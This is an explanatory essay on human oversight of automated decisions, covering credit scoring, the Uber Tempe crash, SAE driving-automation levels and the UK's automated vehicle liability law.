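# Human oversight of algorithmic decisions: autonomy levels, human control and legal liability

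## What the human is there to do, and the kinds of responsibility at stake

Human oversight of algorithmic decisions means giving a person some part in decisions that software makes or largely prepares. Such a decision can be a judgment about someone, such as scoring a credit applicant, or a physical action, such as braking a car. Lawmakers have mostly responded to this automation either by classifying systems by how much they do on their own and attaching duties or liability to each class, or by requiring a person to take part in the decision. The second response is common. In *Humans in the Loop*, the American law professors Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) draw on a survey by Ben Green to count more than forty government policies that require human involvement.

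A German credit case shows that the person who formally makes a decision may have little influence over it. A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after SCHUFA, a private company that rates consumers' creditworthiness, gave it negative information about her. SCHUFA's score is roughly the probability that someone will repay, estimated from how people with similar characteristics have behaved. OQ asked SCHUFA to show her the data it held on her and to erase some that she said was wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers made the actual decisions. Yet according to the facts in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a judgment of the European Union's highest court (the CJEU), banks refuse the loan in almost all cases when the score is insufficient.

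In the second case, an Uber test car with a safety driver inside was driving itself at 40 mph one night in March 2018 when it hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to *Artificial Intelligence and The Problem of Autonomy* (Chesterman, 2019), the software classified her first as an unknown object, then as a vehicle, then as a bicycle. It determined 1.3 seconds before impact that emergency braking was needed, but Uber had disabled that function to avoid erratic driving. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was supposed to intervene, but Uber had not designed the system to alert her. Police concluded that she had most likely been watching a television show for the previous twenty minutes. She reached for the wheel just before the collision and braked after it. Chesterman considers whether Uber, the driver, the maker of the AI system,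 the car or no one was responsible. He observes that "no one" strikes most people as wrong, though they hesitate over how to divide the fault among the rest.

### In, on and out of the loop

The usual terms for the person's position probably come from control theory, where a "loop" is a system's continuous cycle of measuring and adjusting itself. A human is in the loop when a person must act on each case before the system's output takes effect, as when a bank employee must sign every refusal. A human is on the loop when the system acts by itself while a person monitors it and can intervene, which was Vasquez's position. Humans are out of the loop when the output takes effect with nobody reviewing it or able to stop it, as when an employer's software rejects job applicants automatically.

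Each role a human can take has drawbacks. Methnani, Aler Tubella and colleagues (2021) point out in *Let Me Take Over* that a person who must act on every case becomes a bottleneck and may lack the information to influence the result. A supervisor on the loop has to keep track of the system and its surroundings. She also has to trust the system about as much as it deserves, because she will rarely intervene if she trusts it too much and will interrupt constantly if she trusts it too little. Taking people out of the loop altogether makes sense where they would react too slowly, as with a car that overrides its driver to avoid a collision.

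Crootof and her co-authors use "in the loop" more broadly, for anyone involved in a particular decision made together with an algorithm, including supervisors. They apply the term even if the person does the job badly, whereas other writers withhold it from someone who merely rubber-stamps the algorithm's output. The broader usage makes sense because lawmakers regularly put people in these positions without checking whether they can do anything there.

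### Six kinds of responsibility

A prosecutor, an insurer, a regulator and a philosopher may answer the question "Who is responsible?" differently. The table gives the usual test for each kind of responsibility, using "provider" for the organisation that develops or supplies an AI system and "deployer" for the organisation that uses it.

| Kind | What someone must show | Against whom |
|---|---|---|
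| Criminal | A prohibited act, usually with a guilty state of mind such as intent, knowledge or recklessness | The person or company that a prosecutor charges |
| Fault-based civil | Carelessness or intent that caused the claimant's loss | Anyone who owed the claimant a duty, such as a driver, a bank or a developer |
| Strict civil | Harm and its cause, such as a product defect, without proof of carelessness | Usually the producer |
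| Regulatory | Breach of a statutory duty, often whether or not anyone suffered harm | The organisation that carries the duty, such as a provider or deployer |
| Public-law accountability | That an agency exceeded its powers, acted unfairly or weighed irrelevant factors | The agency |
| Moral | Enough knowledge of what was happening, and control over it, to deserve blame | A person, or arguably an organisation |

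Automation complicates these tests in different ways. In criminal law, the difficulty is proving a person's state of mind. The Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, imagines a company whose AI system writes to investors without anyone checking the messages. If some messages are false but no employee knew, an offence that requires knowledge is hard to prove, as PPC Land's *Law Commission publishes discussion paper on AI legal challenges* explains. Knowledge would have been easier to prove if an employee had reviewed the messages.

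Fault-based liability works better, because the harm can usually be traced to someone's careless choice. Matthew Lavy led the drafting of a statement on AI harms by the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group that clarifies how English law applies to new technology. He told the Law Gazette that someone has decided to deploy the AI, and that this use is the main cause of the harm. CMS's *UKJT consultation*, which summarises the consultation draft, says professionals who use AI must take reasonable care in choosing it, supervising it and verifying its output.

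The same draft says that whoever suffers a loss usually bears it if nobody was careless or promised a particular result. The main exception is an AI system built into a tangible product, where strict liability applies. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive goes further. According to the law firm Freshfields, it treats software as a product in its own right and in certain cases presumes the defect or the causal link unless the defendant rebuts it. None of this would have helped OQ, because product liability covers harms such as injury and property damage, not a refused loan.

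OQ made a regulatory complaint to the data protection authority of the state of Hesse. Regulation can also shift the burden of proof. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the organisation that controls the processing must be able to demonstrate that it complies. If a public agency had refused her a benefit, she could also have challenged the decision by arguing that the agency had considered something irrelevant. That argument is harder to make when the system is opaque. According to the law firm Wiggin, the Law Commission is concerned that if nobody can tell which factors went into an AI system's decision, nobody can tell whether some of them were irrelevant.

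Moral responsibility follows none of these rules. A company may owe damages for a defect that no individual could have foreseen, and a person may deserve blame for something no court would act on. Methnani and her colleagues argue that a person's presence does not establish moral responsibility either, since she may have had too little information or controlled only part of the system. A verdict on one kind of responsibility would also not decide the others. If a court convicted the safety driver in Tempe, that would not determine whether Uber had been negligent, whether the car was defective, or how much moral blame the driver deserved.

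### Nine reasons to put a person in the loop

Laws that require human involvement in algorithmic decisions rarely specify the human's role. Crootof and colleagues distinguish nine roles and say that one person may fill several at once.

- Correction. The person catches plain mistakes, counteracts bias, or adapts a sound general answer to an unusual case. A program that estimates the risk of a treatment may assume that blood transfusions are available, and a doctor who knows that the patient is a Jehovah's Witness can adjust for that.
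- Resilience. Someone can take over or shut the system down when it breaks, like a pilot whose autopilot puts the plane into a dive.
- Justification. A person can give reasons, which the people affected can then accept or contest.
- Dignity. On one view, letting a machine settle a serious matter treats the person concerned as an object, and a human decision-maker shows respect.
- Accountability. Somebody is there to answer for the result. This is fair enough if she had the power, information and time to decide. Otherwise she is a "liability sponge", or what the anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls a moral crumple zone, absorbing blame for a system she hardly controlled.
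- Standing in. Her presence is evidence that the organisation has done something about the risks of automation, whether or not she does anything. The three authors suspect that many people in loops today are there for this.
- Friction. People are slow, and sometimes that helps. A rule that a human approve each trade would take much of the speed out of high-frequency trading.
- Protecting jobs. The authors call this the "warm body" role, in which it hardly matters how well the person performs.
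- Linking the system to its users. A customer service agent types in the details and translates the result into ordinary language.

Only some of these purposes are about making better decisions. A legislature might knowingly accept worse decisions to protect dignity or employment, which can be defensible if it does so openly, but often it doesn't. Professions that want to keep their work tend to argue that they catch errors, and once everyone accepts this, it is easy to overlook the option of demanding better software.

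The roles also need different things from the person, as the loan case shows. The judgment doesn't describe the bank's procedure, but suppose an employee must approve every refusal and has full authority to overrule the score. She can slow the process down, speak to the applicant, and take into account a new job that OQ mentions and the score does not reflect. Her signature also lets the bank tell a regulator that a human decided. But she can't explain the score, because, as the CJEU noted, a lender generally does not have the information about how the agency calculated it. She therefore can't serve as a source of reasons, however conscientious she is. For the same reason, she would struggle to spot a wrong entry in SCHUFA's data, which was OQ's complaint.

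If the reviewer were an analyst at SCHUFA, they could see the factors and weights and might give OQ a good explanation, but they would have no power to grant the loan. Crootof and colleagues conclude more generally that a person who corrects errors must be able to change the result, while a person who justifies the result needs to understand how the system reached it but needs no power to change it. A person who serves only as a liability sponge needs neither that power nor that understanding.

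The "almost all cases" finding alone does not prove that reviewers at banks do nothing, because the figure would be the same if every loan officer studied each file and happened to agree with the score. To tell the two apart, one would need to know what the officers looked at and what they did when the score was wrong.

### The trap of adding strengths together

A natural reason for requiring a person is that people and machines are good at different things. Crootof and colleagues argue that regulators who reason this way overlook how the two affect each other when combined. They call this mistake the MABA-MABA trap, after the lists engineers have long made of what "men are better at" and what "machines are better at". The regulator sees that software is consistent but brittle and that humans are slow but sensitive to context, so it adds a human and expects a system that is both consistent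 and sensitive to context. But human slowness can hold up the software and human bias can undo its consistency, while the software's speed leaves the person no time for the contextual judgement she was there to provide.

People who oversee automated systems tend to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong, which is known as automation bias. They also lose skills they no longer practise. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a further difficulty in 1983, which lies in the task itself. An organisation installs automation because it does the job better than the operator, and then asks the operator to check that it is doing the job well.

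The 2017 collision of the destroyer USS John S. McCain shows how the interaction between people and machines can fail. A list of what captains do well and what navigation software does well would not have predicted this failure. The ship's new navigation system was prone to errors, so the captain ran it in manual mode. He did not know that this removed safeguards and let helmsmen at different stations transfer the steering between them without realising it. A display showed which station had control, but the type was so small that neither of two helmsmen noticed. The crew believed they had lost steering, the ship turned into another vessel, and ten sailors died. The Navy charged the captain with homicide, then committed nearly half a billion dollars to fitting a modified version of the same system to its destroyers.

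Human review may still reduce errors. Michigan's unemployment agency ran a system called MIDAS that, without human involvement, accused people of benefit fraud, sent questionnaires to mailboxes many of them no longer checked, and began taking money from their wages and tax refunds if they did not reply. A later audit found that 93 per cent of those accusations were wrong. Among cases that a person had reviewed, 44 per cent were still wrong. Review would have cut the error rate by more than half if the two groups of cases were comparable, but that is far from certain. The state settled a class action by promising to involve a human in every finding of fraud.

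The legal scholar Frank Pasquale is more hopeful about hybrids, and argues that AI which augments human skill gives better results than either alone. Crootof and colleagues accept that this can happen, but object that regulators assume it. They would prefer rules for the whole arrangement, including the interface, the training and the time available, to a bare requirement to have someone present. Software has since taken over much of what their 2023 article listed as human strengths, but their warning doesn't depend on which tasks humans or machines do better. The European Data Protection Supervisor has adopted this warning in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), which cautions that adding a human does not in itself improve outcomes, and that organisations should not use one to deflect accountability for what the system decides.

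### Two questions

Both legal responses to automation rest on an assumption that may be false. The first assumes that liability can be assigned using a system's autonomy level, which classifies the system by which tasks it performs and which remain with a person. But levels describe what designers built a system to do, and the people around it may behave differently. Crootof and colleagues give the example of a car that can drive itself everywhere but whose occupant has a legal incentive to take the wheel. In such a case, the autonomy level may not identify the liable party.

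The other assumption is that requiring human involvement keeps responsibility with someone who could have prevented the harm. In Verfassungsblog's *A Warm Body in the Loop* (2025), Sebastian Schwemer and Ida Koivisto ask whether, in EU law, a human's mere presence implies accountability or is largely symbolic. A required reviewer might catch the error, or she might change nothing except to give people someone to blame.

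## How driving automation levels are assigned

The best-known autonomy levels are the driving levels in J3016, which SAE International, an association of engineers, first issued in 2014. SAE wrote the current edition, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). A revision began in August 2023, according to the entry *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* from DIN, the German standards body, but it has not yet produced a new edition. J3016 is a recommended practice that nobody has to follow, but *From driving automation systems to autonomous vehicles* (2021) describes it as a de facto standard that more and more legal frameworks apply.

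SAE's levels grew out of a 2013 report by Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute on the legal consequences of vehicle automation. SAE adopted most of the report's scale and added a sixth level for full automation, but it describes its levels as technical rather than legal.

J3016 assigns levels to individual features rather than to whole cars. One car might have adaptive cruise control at Level 1, a motorway assistant at Level 2, a traffic-jam feature at Level 3 and automated valet parking at Level 4. The car operates at the level of the feature in use, or at Level 0 when the driver has switched everything off. The phrase "a Level 3 car" is therefore imprecise, and after a crash an investigator would first have to find out which feature was running.

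### Four definitions

The dynamic driving task is everything a driver does in real time to operate a vehicle in traffic. It covers steering, accelerating and braking, watching for and responding to objects and events, planning manoeuvres, and signalling to others. It excludes deciding whether, when and where to travel.

The operational design domain is the set of conditions that the manufacturer designed a feature to work in. One feature's domain might be slow traffic on motorways in fair weather, and another's might be a single military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 mph.

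Fallback is the response required when the system fails or leaves its design domain. A person can perform it by continuing to drive manually. Otherwise, the person or the system brings the vehicle to a minimal risk condition, a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash when the trip can't or shouldn't continue. The vehicle may stop on the hard shoulder or in its lane.

SAE treats driving and fallback as separate abilities, because a system may drive well inside its domain and still be unable to deal with its own failure. Someone else must then be available. At Level 3 this is the "fallback-ready user", who is qualified to drive and receptive to requests from the system. Being receptive is less demanding than monitoring. The user need not watch the road but must react to an alert, just as a person can notice a telephone ringing without listening for it. She must also react without an alert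 to a failure that anyone would feel, such as a tyre blowing out, but SAE doesn't expect her to notice the glass falling out of a wing mirror.

### The sorting questions

J3016 sorts features by five elements, which work as a sequence of questions:

1. Does the feature steer or control speed on a sustained basis? If not, it is Level 0.
2. Does it do both at once? If not, it is Level 1.
3. Does it also do all the watching and responding that the driving task requires? If not, it is Level 2.
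4. Does it also perform the fallback whenever one is needed? If not, it is Level 3.
5. Does it work only within a limited design domain? If so, it is Level 4. If not, it is Level 5.

| Level | Steering and speed | Watching and responding | Fallback | Design domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1, driver assistance | Driver and system share them | Driver | Driver | Limited |
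| 2, partial | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3, conditional | System | System | Fallback-ready user, who then becomes the driver | Limited |
| 4, high | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5, full | System | System | System | Unlimited |

Automatic emergency braking acts only for a moment, so it doesn't meet the "sustained" requirement in the first question and counts as Level 0, however sophisticated it is. Ordinary cruise control is also Level 0, because it holds a speed without responding to traffic.

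The answer to the fourth question must be yes or no. A system that can park itself on a clear hard shoulder but needs a person when there is no shoulder is Level 3, even if it manages without help nearly every time.

"Unlimited" in the last row means that a Level 5 system must manage the roads and conditions that a typically skilled human could manage in its region of the world. It may still stop and wait in a flood or a white-out, and it remains Level 5 even if the manufacturer confines it to the United States for legal or business reasons.

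### A traffic-jam feature at three levels

Suppose a carmaker sells a feature for slow, dense traffic on motorways. In the first version, the feature steers within the lane and keeps its distance from the car ahead. It can detect some things, such as lane markings and the vehicle in front, but it cannot recognise every event, so the driver has to watch for the rest and step in without waiting for a warning. This is a Level 2 feature, and the driver is still driving even if she doesn't need to steer, brake or accelerate for half an hour.

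If the carmaker now has the system do all the watching and responding within its domain, the feature becomes Level 3 and its user may stop supervising. The system must then detect the limits of its domain, operate only within them, and alert the user in time when it needs help. If it comes upon a crash scene that it can't handle, it issues a request to intervene and keeps driving for at least several seconds. The user then takes over and steers around the scene.

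A driver might not respond to a Level 3 system's request to take over, for instance when a traffic jam clears and the system reaches the limit of the conditions it was designed for. The carmaker may have provided for this with what SAE calls a failure mitigation strategy, in which the car stops in its lane and turns on its hazard lights. This doesn't raise the feature to Level 4, because SAE treats the emergency stop as a function of the vehicle and not of the driving system.

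In the third version, the system performs the fallback itself whenever one is needed, so the feature is Level 4 and the person in the driver's seat is a passenger. When the jam clears, the car may still prompt her to drive, since she won't reach her destination otherwise. But if she is asleep, the system will bring the car to a minimal risk condition, so safety doesn't depend on her responding.

A Level 3 car and a Level 4 car can behave identically on the road. A Level 3 car whose user ignored a request to take over may stop in its lane with its hazard lights on, and so may a Level 4 car that is completing its own fallback. Their levels differ because the manufacturer divided the work between the system and the user differently.

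### What lawyers need to know about a level

According to SAE, the manufacturer assigns a feature's level to express its design intent, and no set of tests could conclusively verify that level. To confirm that a feature is Level 4, a tester would have to show that it can perform every fallback that might arise in its domain, and no finite number of trials could show that. A failed trial would not refute the level either, because under J3016 poor performance does not automatically change it. For example, a system designed for Level 5 stays at Level 5 after it meets a road it can't drive on.

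A level is therefore more like a promise than a measurement. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language explanation of J3016, says that a developer that states a level and a design domain is promising the public what the feature can do. This can help an injured person, who could argue that the developer broke its promise because it had said nobody needed to watch the road, and the car hit something that a person watching would have seen.

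Anyone who wants to prove that a car is defective needs a standard other than SAE's J3016, which imposes no requirements that the car could violate. If a company labels a feature Level 4 but sometimes relies on a remote person for the fallback, the label is wrong and the feature is Level 3. SAE says it would be improper to conclude from this that the feature is unsafe or "non-compliant". Meeting a level's definition doesn't show that a vehicle is safe, either. Philip Koopman, who works on automated vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, warns in *Defining Safe Level 2 & Level 3 Vehicles* (2021) that a Level 2 or Level 3 vehicle that does only the minimum the definitions demand is unlikely to be safe.

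SAE also treats the levels as mutually exclusive and doesn't allow fractional ones. A feature can't be both Level 3 and Level 4, or a "partial" Level 4, or Level 2.5. Barbara Wendling, who chaired the committee, told Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021) that there is no such thing as "Level 2-Plus" either. The rule is meant to keep the division of roles clear, since a "Level 2.5" would leave open whether the person has to watch the road.

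The sorting questions are cumulative, so each step up gives the system more to do, and SAE itself writes of "higher" levels. This makes its claim that the levels are "nominal, rather than ordinal" harder to accept as it stands. SAE means that the numbers are only names and that Level 4 is not "better" than Level 3. It is right that the order does not reflect merit or technical difficulty. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have been at Level 4 for decades, while a Level 3 feature that handles open roads, mixed traffic and bad weather is much harder to build.

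SAE J3016 avoids saying that a driver or a system "has control" and instead specifies who performs the driving task. In law, "control", "actual physical control" and "ability to control" can mean different things, and none of these need match what an engineer means by a control loop. Saying that a driver lacks control might also wrongly suggest that she has lost all authority over the car. J3016 cautions that even its own terms, such as "driver" and "operate", may have other meanings in law. It also rejects the term "autonomous", partly because lawyers use autonomy to mean self-government, whereas these systems follow algorithms and their users' commands.

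### The sleeping user and the supervised prototype

Because SAE relies on design intent, a person who falls asleep in the driver's seat while a Level 3 feature is driving is still the fallback-ready user. The formal definition describes such a user as someone who is receptive, which a sleeper isn't, but SAE explains elsewhere in the document that a "role" is what the design expects of a person, whatever she actually does.

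This is probably the more sensible reading for a lawyer, because if the role depended on being awake, a user could shed her duties by falling asleep. But it also means that a court can learn from the label "fallback-ready user" only who was supposed to respond to an alert, not whether she was able to take over.

SAE also assigns a prototype the level of its intended production design. A company may test a feature designed for Level 4 with a safety driver who watches the road and intervenes when necessary. The safety driver does much the same work as a Level 2 driver, but SAE says it is incorrect to call the feature Level 2. If Uber intended the software in its Tempe test car to eventually drive with nobody ready to take over, that software was at least Level 4 on the night of the crash, even though the safety driver was the only fallback.

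Companies have a reason to understate a vehicle's automation level. In Streetsblog USA's *We're Using the Wrong Tools to Educate Drivers About Vehicle Automation* (2021), Koopman describes a "level two loophole" in which a company testing more advanced technology on public roads can try to escape oversight by claiming Level 2 because a human is at the wheel. J3016 explicitly rules out that argument, but it offers much less protection against a company that says it never intended anything beyond Level 2, because the level depends on the company's own intention.

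### Criticism of the scale

Many people find the levels confusing. In *A Driver-Centric User's Guide to Vehicle Automation Modes* (2021), Koopman argues that this is because the levels reflect an engineer's perspective, while drivers need to know their own responsibilities. The AgeLab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested how well consumers understood SAE's terms and various alternatives, then proposed a scheme for consumers in *Towards a Human-Centric Taxonomy of Automation Types*.

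Some of the confusion comes from marketing, though. In November 2026 Tesla dropped the name "Full Self-Driving" in Europe in favour of "Tesla Assisted Driving". Salisbury (2026) reports in *Tesla Assisted Driving the FSD rebrand aims to unlock Europe* that Germany's transport minister had called the old name misleading, and that the ministry argued that the system does not take over the full driving task. *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) uses the term "autonowashing" for presenting driver assistance as more autonomous than it is. This is hardly a fault in J3016, which advises against the term "self-driving". "Level 2" would have been a more accurate name, but it would have meant little to most buyers.

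A second complaint is that the scale combines how much of the driving a system does with where and when it can do it, which are separate matters. SAE concedes this and says it merged the two for simplicity. As a result, one level can cover very different machines. The airport shuttle and a robotaxi in a busy city are both Level 4. SAE's remedy is to state the design domain alongside the level. That works for engineers, but people writing advertisements or statutes can easily leave the domain out.

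Marc Canellas and Rachel Haga, who have studied how people work with automation in aviation and the military, argue in *Unsafe At Any Level* (2020) that a scale based on which tasks the human and the machine each do ignores how the two are supposed to work together. Level 2 gives the machine whatever engineers can automate and leaves the human the rest, on the assumption that the leftover tasks are coherent and that a person can do them. They compare the driver to a member of a two-person team who never sees the instructions, may have to finish the job without notice, and takes all the blame if it fails. They also cite Thomas Sheridan, who originated levels of automation in 1978, as saying that he never meant them to prescribe design and that the driving levels do not suit their context.

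Other gaps concern the handover between driver and system. *Toward AI standardization* (2025) notes that J3016 doesn't describe how the two interact when the level changes during a trip, as when a car leaves the motorway for city streets. *From driving automation systems to autonomous vehicles* adds that the requirements for a safe transition are undefined, though it concludes that the levels are a solid basis and worth improving rather than discarding.

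SAE answers most of this criticism by saying that J3016 only describes roles. Wendling calls it a convention that could have been different but is comprehensive and coherent, and points out that without it the critics would lack the vocabulary for their objections. In SAE International's *SAE Revises Levels of Driving Automation* (2021), she compares it to a constitution, which stays general while other SAE groups work out the details. This is a good reply to Canellas and Haga as far as the document itself goes, because J3016 lists who does what without claiming that the arrangement is wise. Much of their criticism belongs with the regulators and manufacturers who treat the list as an endorsement.

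This is a weaker reply to the complaint about public confusion, because SAE intended the levels partly for public use. Its guiding principles include usefulness in law, the media and public discourse, and it names settling the scope of laws and regulations as one purpose of the levels.

Self-classification is the most serious problem for law, and the reply doesn't address it. Letting manufacturers assign the levels is harmless while the levels are only vocabulary, but once a legislature attaches duties to them, a manufacturer that chooses its level also chooses its duties. Koopman proposes a partial fix in *Time to Formally Define Level 2+ Vehicle Automation* (2024). He would define "Level 2+" as any Level 2 feature that can also turn at an intersection or take a motorway exit, and regulate it together with Level 3. SAE forbids the label, and the boundary is somewhat arbitrary, as Koopman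 more or less admits. But a regulator could tell whether a feature meets the definition by watching the car, without asking the manufacturer what it intended.

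## From a driving level to a liable party

A driving level describes what a manufacturer intends a feature to do. It doesn't make anyone liable, so lawmakers still have to decide what legal consequences follow. Where they have done so, the law usually assigns liability in three steps. First, an official decision or a statutory definition sets the feature's legal status. That status then determines whether the person inside is a driver, a passenger or something in between. Finally, the person's role determines who can be prosecuted, who pays the victim first, and who ultimately bears the loss.

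These last three can be different parties. In Great Britain, a person behind the wheel may be immune from prosecution for a crash, while an insurer pays the victim and then tries to recover the money from the manufacturer. British law sets out these steps in unusual detail, although most of the scheme was not yet in operation in late 2026.

### Why Britain did not adopt the SAE levels

The British scheme grew out of a four-year review by the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission. Their final report, *Automated Vehicles* (2022), recommended one legal threshold, "self-driving", in place of six levels. The Commissions wanted a regulator to verify that a feature drives well enough for the law to treat its user differently from a driver, rather than relying on the manufacturer's intention.

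They also doubted that the distinction between Levels 3 and 4 could have any legal significance, since cars at either level may end up making the same stop in their lane. Their recommendations therefore do not distinguish between the two levels.

The Commissions disagreed with SAE mainly over what a person who isn't watching the road can be expected to notice. At Level 3, SAE expects her to deal with a tyre blowout without an alert, which the Commissions thought was too much to expect. Even fully attentive drivers often handle blowouts badly, typically by braking hard, and 612 people died in tyre-related crashes in the United States in 2019. Someone looking up from her email would probably handle a blowout worse than the software would.

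Other countries expect even more of the user. German law requires her to take over when "obvious circumstances" show that the conditions for using the system no longer hold, and members of the upper house of the German parliament suggested important road signs and bad weather as examples. France requires her to make way for emergency vehicles, which assumes that she can hear a siren, although she may be playing music or be deaf. The Law Commissions worried that legislators would fill such lists with whatever the software could not do, rather than things a distracted person could realistically respond to, leaving the user to take the blame for gaps in the system.

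Under their rule, a feature counts as self-driving only if it is safe enough when the user responds only to a clear and timely demand to take over. This matches no SAE level. The rule requires more of the system than Level 3 does, because the user need not react to a tire blowout, but it may require less than Level 4, because the safety case can rely on the user responding to the demand.

A substantial minority of those the Commissions consulted wanted a stricter rule, requiring a car to stop safely outside any live lane of traffic if its user did not respond. The Commissions replied that on motorways without a hard shoulder this would demand more of software than of a human driver, and could delay the technology for too long. They settled on a controlled stop in lane with hazard lights flashing as a minimum, and left regulators free to require more. This compromise is defensible, but safety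 still depends partly on whether a disengaged person responds in time.

### What the official decides

The UK Parliament largely followed this advice in the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*. A vehicle passes the Act's "self-driving test" if it is designed or adapted so that a feature will let it travel autonomously, and if it can do so safely and legally. A vehicle travels autonomously when its equipment controls it and no individual is monitoring it or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention". "Safely" means to an acceptably safe standard, and "legally" means with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction.

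The manufacturer's intention remains part of the test, but the Secretary of State must now also be satisfied that the vehicle can do what its maker intends. This deals with much of the problem of manufacturers choosing their own level, at least when a company overstates what its car can do. A company that understates what its car can do can choose not to apply, which leaves its customers as ordinary drivers with all of a driver's liability, however capable the software is.

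For each feature, the authorisation must specify where and in what circumstances it passes the test, how it switches on and off, and whether it needs a "user-in-charge". If a car has several authorised features, it must be possible to tell which one was on at any given moment. After a crash, an investigator would therefore only need to establish which feature was running and look up its status in a public register, without having to classify the car as a whole.

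The Act also requires every authorised vehicle to have an "authorised self-driving entity", which has general responsibility for ensuring that the vehicle continues to pass the test. The entity may be the carmaker, the software developer or a joint venture between them. It must be of good repute and good financial standing. The Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025) suggests that it should have enough money to keep updating the software throughout the vehicle's life.

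If an authorised car runs a red light, the regulator deals with this entity, not the person inside. It can issue fines, compliance notices and redress notices. The Secretary of State can also vary, suspend or withdraw the authorisation without the entity's agreement after a single traffic infraction. The entity can be prosecuted if it misleads regulators about safety, but bad driving by the software is normally a regulatory matter. The Law Commissions wanted to emphasise finding out what happened and preventing a repeat.

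Some features need no user-in-charge, so anyone in the vehicle is just a passenger. A licensed operator oversees the journey and has general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems. Its staff may advise the software from a remote centre, for example by identifying an object in the road. The Commissions did not regard remote steering or braking as self-driving, because a human is then driving.

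### The user-in-charge

The person behind the wheel becomes the user-in-charge when an authorised feature of the relevant kind is on and she is in a position to control the vehicle but is not doing so. According to the Department for Transport, she must be awake, licensed, sober and in the driving seat. She may not use her phone, but she may use the car's built-in screen, which switches off if she has to take over driving.

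Suppose she is reading email on that screen while the car drives her through a motorway jam, and the car changes lanes into a motorcyclist. Under rules the UK Parliament enacted in 2024, she commits no offence arising from the way the vehicle was driven. The immunity covers steering, speed, signalling and lighting, but not her own condition, so she could still face prosecution for being drunk.

When the jam clears, the car may issue a "transition demand" for her to take control by the end of a set period. Regulators must impose requirements designed to ensure that she can perceive the demand and has enough time to prepare and take over, and that the car continues to drive safely and legally while she does. She keeps her immunity throughout the period.

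If she takes over in time, she is a driver again, but she is not automatically responsible for the car's earlier mistakes. The car might hand over control just after getting into a position where nobody could have avoided an offence. She is protected if the offence results from what the car did earlier and not also from her driving less well than a careful and competent driver would have in the circumstances.

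If she ignores the demand, her immunity ends when the period does, even though she has not touched the wheel. The law then treats her as a driver doing whatever she is actually doing, in this case reading email at motorway speed. However, the car must be able to deal safely with a user who doesn't respond, and she keeps her immunity if an offence results from its failure to meet that requirement.

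A defendant who relies on the immunity must prove that she was the user-in-charge at the time, and generally that the transition period had not ended. If she argues instead that the car failed to cope when she did not respond, she need only produce enough evidence to raise the issue, and the prosecution must then disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. In either case she would need the car's records, which someone else will usually hold.

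The user-in-charge remains responsible for unpaid tolls, and for where the car is parked if she chooses to leave it there. She loses her immunity if she deliberately tampers with the equipment to make the feature work outside its authorised conditions. If she climbs into the back seat, she keeps her legal responsibilities as user-in-charge until someone else takes over or the feature switches off.

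These rules partly solve the problem of the sleeping user. A court can learn from her SAE role only what she was supposed to do, but British law adds a deadline after which she is answerable. The regulator decides in advance, for everyone who may use the feature, whether that deadline is long enough for a person to take over, and the immunity rules do not reopen the question in her case.

### Who pays first, and who pays last

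Compensation falls under a separate, older statute, the UK Parliament's *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018*. If an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer is liable for the damage. The victim does not have to prove that anyone was careless or that the car was defective, and the car need only have partly caused the accident. A vehicle counts as driving itself only if no one is controlling it or needs to monitor it, so an accident with a Level 2 feature never qualifies.

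The insurer must also compensate the person behind the wheel if she is hurt, which ordinary compulsory motor insurance does not require. The duty excludes damage to the car itself. If the victim was partly to blame, the court reduces the award, treating the car's behaviour as if it were the insurer's fault. The insurer owes nothing to the person in charge if the accident was wholly due to her negligence in letting the car start driving itself when that was not appropriate. It may also refuse an insured person's claim if the accident resulted directly from her failure to install an update that she knew, or should have known, was critical to safety. If someone else is injured because of that failure, the insurer must still pay the victim and then try to recover the money from her.

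After paying the victim, the insurer can claim from anyone else who would have been liable to the victim, such as another driver or the vehicle's producer. To do so, it must prove carelessness or a defect, which the victim didn't have to do. The 2018 Act therefore moves the dispute over who ultimately bears the loss from an injured person to an insurance company, which can more easily wait and pay for experts. If the insurer can't prove a defect, it bears the loss and presumably passes it on to motorists through their premiums.

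Much also depends under the scheme on whether the system was on at the moment of impact. According to the Department for Transport, an injured user can claim compensation from the insurer if the system was on and caused the crash. If it was off and she caused the crash, she pays the excess, loses any no-claims discount, and gets nothing for her injuries unless she bought extra cover. Guidelines being prepared at the United Nations would have cars record when the system starts and stops, when a human brakes or steers while it is on, and when the car detects a collision. The department was still working out with insurers and manufacturers how quickly and in what format companies should share such data.

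### What was in force in late 2026

The insurance provisions of the 2018 Act have been in force since April 2021. The 2024 Act is taking effect in stages. According to the law firm Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026), the rules on permits for automated taxi and bus services took effect on 15 May 2026. From 7 January 2027, companies may not use words such as "self-driving", "driverless" or "autonomous" to market a vehicle to British users unless the government has listed or authorised it as able to drive itself. This gives manufacturers some reason not to understate what their cars can do, because a manufacturer that leaves all liability with the driver must give up the most attractive marketing terms.

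The Secretary of State cannot authorise any vehicle until Parliament has approved a statement of safety principles, which must aim for a standard at least as high as that of careful and competent human drivers. A public consultation on the draft closed in September 2026. Lightwood, the responsible minister, said the government would put the statement before Parliament in 2027 (*New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*, 2026). CMS expects full implementation in the second half of that year (*UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, 2026). Since only an authorised vehicle can have a user-in-charge, nobody in Britain can yet claim the immunity.

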